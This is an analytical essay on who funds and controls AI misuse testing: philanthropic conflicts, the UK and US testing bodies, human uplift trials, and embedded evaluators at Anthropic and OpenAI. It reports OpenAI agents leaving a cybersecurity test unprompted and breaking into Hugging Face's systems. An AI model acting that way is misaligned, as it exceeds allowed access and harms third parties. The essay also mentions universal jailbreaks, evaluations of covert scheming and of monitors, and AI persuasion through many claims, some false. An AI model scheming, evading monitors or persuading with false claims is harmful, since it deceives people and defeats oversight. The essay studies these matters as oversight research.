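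This is a sensible policy for employees. But the disclosures it describes go to colleagues and lawyers, so outside readers of a study can't see who withdrew from the decision to fund it. The policy also doesn't mention shares that the donors or their charities own.

That omission will matter more if AI companies' shareholders become the main donors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Fortune (2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion in June. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion in annual donations, compared with the roughly $2 billion Coefficient expects to give to all causes in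 2026.

Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that people expect it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is a fair claim now, because Moskovitz and Tuna have provided most of the money so far, but it would be harder to make if most of the money came from Anthropic's staff.

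If such gifts paid for an uplift study of an Anthropic model, a bad result could reduce the value of any shares the donors still held. A bad result in a study of an OpenAI model would hurt one of Anthropic's competitors. Coefficient could protect researchers from both pressures by giving donors no say over individual grants, and donors could help by selling their shares before the research starts.

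TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different worry, that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just as the case for scrutiny grows stronger. A smaller budget is plausible where donors haven't yet given the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument that completed gifts would be safe, unlike the grants that recipients had to return after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Whether the case for scrutiny would grow stronger depends on why the shares fell. If AI had turned out to be less capable than investors hoped, there would be less to scrutinise, but if the cause was a serious accident, researchers could lose funding when they were most needed.

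The other main channel is the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. One of its main areas is protecting society against the risks of AI, and Berger says its interests overlap with Coefficient's. The foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, so if it paid for an uplift study of an OpenAI model, the result could affect the value of its endowment.

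## Government testing: the UK AI Security Institute and Los Alamos

Government funding avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a charity owns shares in a company whose models it pays to study. But the ministers who pay for testing usually also want AI companies to invest in their country, and neither the British nor the American testing body can force a developer to hand over a model. Public money has still paid for one of the largest experiments on AI misuse and one of the smallest.

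### The UK institute's money and powers

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. That sum would pay for more than 40 trials like Active Site's, although the institute also tests models for many other dangers. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

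The institute has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) It is well connected, however. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These links give companies a reason to cooperate, but they also put the people who produce the evidence very close to the politicians who have to act on it.

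Developers let the UK AI Security Institute send requests to models running on the developers' computers, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. The institute often can't train the models further, though a capable attacker who stole one could. It says this is one reason its tests may understate what the models can do.

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025 and drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute did not name the models or companies in the results, and it withheld its methods for the most dangerous tasks. It also did not say whether developers can comment on, delay or redact findings before publication. This matters little for an anonymous report, because a company gains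 almost nothing by censoring a result that nobody can trace to it, but it would matter a great deal for a study of one unreleased model.

### Novices and viruses

The Trends Report contains two findings about novices and biology. For the first, the institute asked novices to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recreating a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

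The uplift implied by an odds ratio of 4.7 depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 2% of people succeed with the internet alone, about 9% succeed with AI. If 40% succeed with the internet alone, about 76% succeed with AI. The institute published neither success rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if very few people succeed without AI.

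The institute did not give the number of participants either. If the interval is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, its width implies that the institute collected at least about 260 protocols. That is a respectable number, though each person may have written more than one.

Grading is a bigger worry. The institute uses AI models to score protocols that other AI models write by themselves, on a scale of ten, and it checked some of them in a laboratory. If it graded the novices' work the same way, the AI graders may have given higher scores to text that resembled their own, which would have favoured the one group that had help from a chatbot.

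The institute's second finding was that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates, task descriptions or comparison with people who lacked AI.

This is not evidence of uplift, because there was no comparison group. In Active Site's trial, five people in the control group completed all the core tasks without AI. The link between AI use and success isn't convincing either, because a determined novice will probably both ask more questions and try harder. The heaviest AI users in Active Site's trial did no better than others at growing cells.

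The missing scores, like those missing from Anthropic's chemical trial, would not help an attacker. The institute said it hoped to release more of these results. Until it does, the Active Site trial is a much better guide to what novices can do in a laboratory, despite its small number of successes.

### A hacking trial by a contractor

The institute also pays other organisations to run studies. It commissioned RAND to run the trial described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks, each a chain of steps from the first break-in to the final goal. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

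Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical experience, but most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have given them the basic skills, or just the motivation, to keep going.

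An 18-point gain would be important if real, but the trial may have been too small to confirm it. If half the participants were novices and AI raised their success rate from 30% to 48%, a trial of this size would have less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The models also refused some requests from half of their users, so the trial may understate what they could do with their safeguards off. A government institute is one of the few bodies that could have arranged to test them without safeguards too.

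RAND reviews its reports before publication and warns that they don't necessarily reflect its clients' views. In this report, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. Such a rule would give RAND's client more evidence and probably create more work for organisations like RAND. The rule may still be a good idea, but a mostly null result does little to support it.

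### AI against professional persuaders

The institute's best-documented study is about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations. The institute supported the work, and five of the eight authors list it as an affiliation, three of them alongside the University of Oxford.

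In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) |
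|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two long coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they did slightly better but still lost.

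Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims.

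In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as "more than 3x" as effective. The gap of about 15p is well established, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

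The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading might not matter to a campaign that reached voters the night before an election, but it counts against the idea that one conversation with a chatbot can permanently change someone's politics.

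The study compared AI with the people it might replace, so the results show what a campaign or a fraudster might gain by using a chatbot instead of hiring staff. It was not strictly a human uplift study, because none of the human persuaders used AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent it. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and strangers on the internet are usually harder to engage for 14 minutes.

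Readers can check this study far more easily than the findings about novices. Hackenburg and colleagues registered all four experiments in advance, named the models, and released their code and most of the data. They published 24 sample conversations but withheld the rest under the institute's policy, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. It also helped that the researchers could use commercial models, since a chatbot can argue for a charity with its safeguards in place.

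### If a developer refused access

The institute has published findings that go against developers' interests. It reported finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests, for every system it had tested. More recently, it found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That finding is unwelcome both to companies that charge for closed models and to open-weight developers who want to avoid regulation.

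The second finding depended little on developers' cooperation, because the institute could download the open-weight models. If a developer of closed models stopped cooperating, the institute could still pay to use the public version, provided the terms of service allowed the testing. It could have done the persuasion study that way, and probably RAND's hacking trial too.

If a company refused to cooperate, the institute would lose early access to its models and to any versions with weaker safeguards. A government needs both to find out, before a model's release, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute has no power to demand them, so it could only complain to ministers or tell the public. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents with their models that cite vulnerabilities the institute found, and Google DeepMind has signed a research agreement with it, so a public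 refusal would embarrass any of the three. A company that cared less about its reputation in Britain would have little reason to worry about that.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The American government has also paid for a human uplift study, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had only ten participants, all Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model that was already a year old when the paper appeared in December 2025.

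Over three days, each person tried to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria would make a precursor of insulin. The laboratory supplied the materials and equipment, and people who failed could try again.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

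These numbers are almost no use for estimating the size of any uplift, as the researchers acknowledged. With five people in each group, only a lopsided result, such as five successes against one, would have been statistically significant. Staff gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so some of the successes were partly due to their help. The task was also too easy to leave much room for AI to help, because most people without AI eventually managed it.

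The observations are more useful than the scores because a developer could use them to work out where help with laboratory equipment is weak, or which kind of help to block. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. People found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The text version used in the final study was better, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

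The researchers argue for giving up on statistical significance partly because people vary so much and partly because, they say, nobody currently uses the results for "go/no-go" decisions. The second reason is wrong, or at least out of date, because Anthropic used an uplift ratio to help decide how to protect Claude Opus 4 seven months before the paper came out. A company deciding whether to add protections needs some idea of how large the effect is, even if it has a detailed description of what people did. The researchers' better proposal is to run a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find the exact points at which AI helps, and then turn those points into tests that are cheap to repeat on each new model.

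Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research programme, and a national security fellowship supported the lead author. OpenAI gave no money, but it provided access to ChatGPT, and the researchers thank two of its employees for technical help and discussions. They disclosed the access alongside their funding and declared no other conflicts. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the result.

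### What secrecy buys, and what it costs

A university could have run this pilot, but a national laboratory can also do work that a university or charity couldn't. It has guarded buildings, staff with security clearances, and access to secret knowledge of how real weapons programmes succeeded or failed. An outside researcher has to guess from published sources which step of making a weapon is the hardest. A government scientist may know, and can test whether AI helps with that step itself rather than with a harmless substitute. The scientist can also record the result where an attacker is unlikely to read it.

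Outsiders can't see what the government chose not to publish. If Los Alamos ran more studies and classified the alarming ones, the public record would make AI look safer than it is. An agency that wanted a bigger budget could instead release only the alarming results. I don't know of any evidence that either has happened, but classified work would leave very little public evidence.

Governments could partly remedy this by announcing each study before it starts and later publishing at least the number of participants, the size of the effect and the date, even if the task stays secret. The UK institute did some of this with its figure of 4.7, naming the general task and giving an interval without publishing instructions for making anything.

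### The American centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the name and told the centre to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate models. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

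Funding for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has not kept up with its work. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Other proposals would let the Commerce Department license outside evaluators.

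In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Chris Fall, then its director, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding advanced AI.

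This is excellent access on paper, but the announcement contained no results. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website later that month without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre may have done valuable work on misuse this year, including studies with human participants, but the public cannot judge that work.

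The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily. By November the centre still had no permanent director.

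Meanwhile the White House was taking closer control of the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

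The official has a point, because a test does no good if nobody with power pays attention to it. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable, yet its findings seem to have had little influence. But a closer relationship with the White House makes it harder to publish a result that contradicts the president. Before creating a new AI task force in October, Donald Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. An official who found that an American model made it much easier to build a weapon would have to report this to people who work for Trump.

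### Testing an industry while promoting it

British ministers also want to build up the country's AI industry. The October 2026 budget that gave the institute £120 million set aside £140 million to support British AI, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The budget also included £165 million for a new programme to defend against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that Google DeepMind will contribute expertise.

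The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million, and the programme is separate from the institute. Even so, the companies' contribution may exceed the government's at face value. The government is accepting a large gift for its biological defences from two companies whose models it tests for biological dangers. A minister who receives a damaging test result could take the gift into account even if nobody threatens to withdraw it.

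The government responds that safety and growth go together. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that the country will get the economic benefits of AI only if it can withstand the threats, and that security spending gives investors the confidence to build in Britain. This is true of protecting hospitals from hackers, but it is less convincing when the institute finds a reason to delay a product the government hopes to use or one made by a company it hopes to attract.

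techUK had itself asked for more money for the institute. That could mean that companies value a credible tester, or that they have found this one easy to live with. Both are probably true of a body that mostly reports problems to developers in private and cannot order them to do anything.

Britain's institute has one advantage over the American centre, which tests companies that the president has promised to "cherish". Most of the developers whose models the institute tests are foreign, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A bad result might therefore lose the government some goodwill and investment, but it would rarely hurt a leading British company.

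## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart can make a developer open its offices to inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised to bring in embedded evaluators and let them publish their findings. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but the agreements differ a good deal in what they let evaluators see and say. An evaluator that studies whether AI systems might escape their developers' control got the best terms. Anthropic's outside reviewer for chemical and biological weapons still needed permission to publish.

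### From the pledges to the contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise in a 12 September essay that urged the industry to slow down. He said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him, and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

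In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That ban would make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and tell which of them is unusually careless.

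Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

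Reuters' sources were anonymous, but OpenAI had certainly asked for approval rights before. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement in June, less than three months before OpenAI endorsed editorial independence. OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's public summary. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the summary.

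The worry about leaks is reasonable. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. This is a good argument for strict rules about laptops and networks, but a much weaker one for letting a company edit an evaluator's conclusions.

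Evaluators had published their own demands before Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from September that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access.

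### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. It fears the architecture could leak, since METR's staff may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

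Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was excessive, without revealing the redacted material. In return, METR keeps the team isolated, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

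Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR's are the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. The step from the lowest tier to the middle one matters most to a reader deciding whether to trust a report, because above the lowest tier Anthropic can't stop publication.

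Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, for example, and can't dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them.

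METR's six-person team can't read everything Anthropic produces, but it could work like an auditor who checks one invoice in fifty, which can deter fraud if nobody knows which one it will be. This requires that Anthropic can't predict where the team will look, so the breadth of the team's access probably matters more than its size.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length, along with Apollo Research's account of its own terms.

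Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) run. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models for misbehaviour.

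Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The second project could be the most valuable of all, because outsiders rarely see how companies use test results to make decisions.

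Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models as they work, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and by the usual classification it is closer to second-party than third-party evaluation. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the chance of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

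Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argued, correctly on the published terms, that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI tied the work to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes these assessments as a first phase, so the access may widen.

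### The terms compared

The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI are the same size, which makes their terms easy to compare. Anthropic described the terms for METR's team, while most of the information about the terms for Apollo's team comes from Apollo itself.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
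| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Answer to redactions | METR can dispute them in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

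The two arrangements differ most in their rules on access. METR can see everything except a few things Anthropic lists, while Apollo can see only what it and OpenAI have agreed on. An evaluator working from an agreed list will have trouble finding problems in material that nobody thought to include. OpenAI also knows in advance which models and periods Apollo will examine, so the pilot gives OpenAI little reason to be careful with other models or at other times.

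Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, and a company can be held to a statement it signs. But a company would rather not confirm some of the most useful things its employees could tell an evaluator. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to attest to something, which gives readers a hint, but the hint would be stronger if Apollo could also talk to people OpenAI had not chosen. Apollo also has to send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI.

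OpenAI has promised not to redact anything simply because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because most damaging findings about unreleased models also contain confidential information. Anthropic's fixed categories should leave less room for argument, depending on how narrow they turn out to be. METR has said that its report from inside Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

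METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. OpenAI will give Apollo Research the tools and computing power it needs for its tests, which is payment in kind, but it is unclear whether OpenAI also pays a fee. Apollo ought to disclose this in its reports, because its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated.

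### What a developer cuts

A report METR published on 5 November gives some idea of the effects of redaction. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure very uncertain.

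Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence, and readers lack most of the material that would help them take a side.

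Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted the criticism but defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The second reason is serious but also very convenient for Anthropic, because the details that would speed up a rival are mostly the ones that give Anthropic its lead.

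This project began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so it does not test the new terms. Those terms should allow fewer cuts. But Anthropic still regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so a report from the embedded team on the same subject might lose many of the same passages.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic disliked the finding. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast. But its chief executive had just asked the whole industry to slow down. Publication is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a result that was plainly bad for it.

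METR's staff felt free to disagree with Anthropic about what the result meant. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, which left the official verdict with the company even though outsiders had supplied the measurement.

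### What is left for misuse

OpenAI says its first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". All four deal mainly with how the models behave or how the company tests and monitors that behavior. None examines whether a member of the public could use a released model to make a weapon, commit fraud or break into a network.

Starting there is understandable. In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, left a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Embedding also suits the study of such behaviour because the evidence is in training records and internal logs. Researchers running a human uplift study need a model with its safeguards off, but they don't need to work inside the developer. OpenAI gave METR something similar for the June evaluation, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that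 it called "railfree".

An embedded evaluator could still contribute a lot to uplift studies after the data are collected, without another trial. At Anthropic, a biosecurity specialist with METR's access might have been able to answer Epoch AI's question about the range of scores in the 2025 weapons trial. The specialist could also have compared the old and new versions of Deloitte's rubric, looked up the chemists' missing scores, and asked whether staff disagreed about the decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

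SecureBio is the obvious candidate, but as of October Anthropic had placed it in the lowest tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it. That explanation doesn't fit SecureBio well, because the two organisations had already worked together.

A better argument for caution is that a careless sentence about biology could help someone cause harm, while one about Anthropic's research speed would mostly help its competitors. But SecureBio's staff are biosecurity specialists who already redact their own work for this reason. Anthropic could also move SecureBio to the middle tier, where it could still remove dangerous details but could not block the whole report. Trade secrecy should also be less of an obstacle than it was for METR's report, because a rival could learn almost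 nothing about how to build a better model from the average score of ten people who planned an attack with Claude.

For now, outside evaluators have scrutinized Anthropic much more on loss of control than on weapons. METR reviewed the two sections of the company's August risk report on misalignment and automated research, and had published both reviews by 5 November. In mid-October SecureBio was still reviewing the weapons chapter. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends an outside assessment of the non-public weapons evidence at every major model release. That would be more useful than a review of a periodic report, which may reach the public months after people have started using the model.

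METR is unlikely to fill the gap. It describes its purpose as finding out whether developers "are on track to lose control" of their most advanced AI agents. If Anthropic and OpenAI count their work with METR towards a promise of independent evaluation, they could truthfully say they had kept it even if nobody outside the companies had examined an uplift study.

### METR's money

METR has more money than most organisations in this field. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the American testing centre's $10 million for the year, though donors may spread the payments over several years.

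METR's money comes from donations. It thanks the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, for its first large grant, and lists later support from Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The European AI Office also pays METR a small amount for technical advice. Some of these philanthropies also gave to the AI Safety Fund.

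METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from them, which means free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its rule on donations from the companies' employees has become stricter. METR's founder wrote in an earlier post that it was open to such gifts as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers or make up half of its funding, and added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*

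The stricter rule addresses an obvious conflict of interest, because those employees often own shares that could lose value after a bad report. But if an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers independently decide to support METR, the rule may not cover the donation, because the employee neither made nor directed it. This hardly matters while such gifts are small, but it could matter a good deal if Anthropic's staff give away as much as people expect.

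Other evaluators have different rules on payment. AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, and Brundage said it took no compensation for a recent audit of Google DeepMind (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). Apollo argues for fair pay because it thinks evaluation should grow into a profession like those in larger, established industries. It has a point about scale, since philanthropists may not want to fund every company's routine tests indefinitely. METR's policy is still easier to trust, but it depends on continued donations.

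### What an unpaid evaluator still depends on

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack for the public. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which METR takes no compensation. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

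OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried that a report that went badly for OpenAI might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this worry had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

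This is an unusually candid description of how dependence on access works. Nobody at OpenAI had to threaten anyone, and the worry was public-spirited, since everyone would learn less if companies stopped letting investigators in. But the same reasoning could justify softening every report, because there will always be a next incident. Readers also can't tell which sentences it changed in this report.

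With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy the tokens it now gets free, but it would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, training records and incident transcripts, which nobody sells. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with this sort of access "know that it comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

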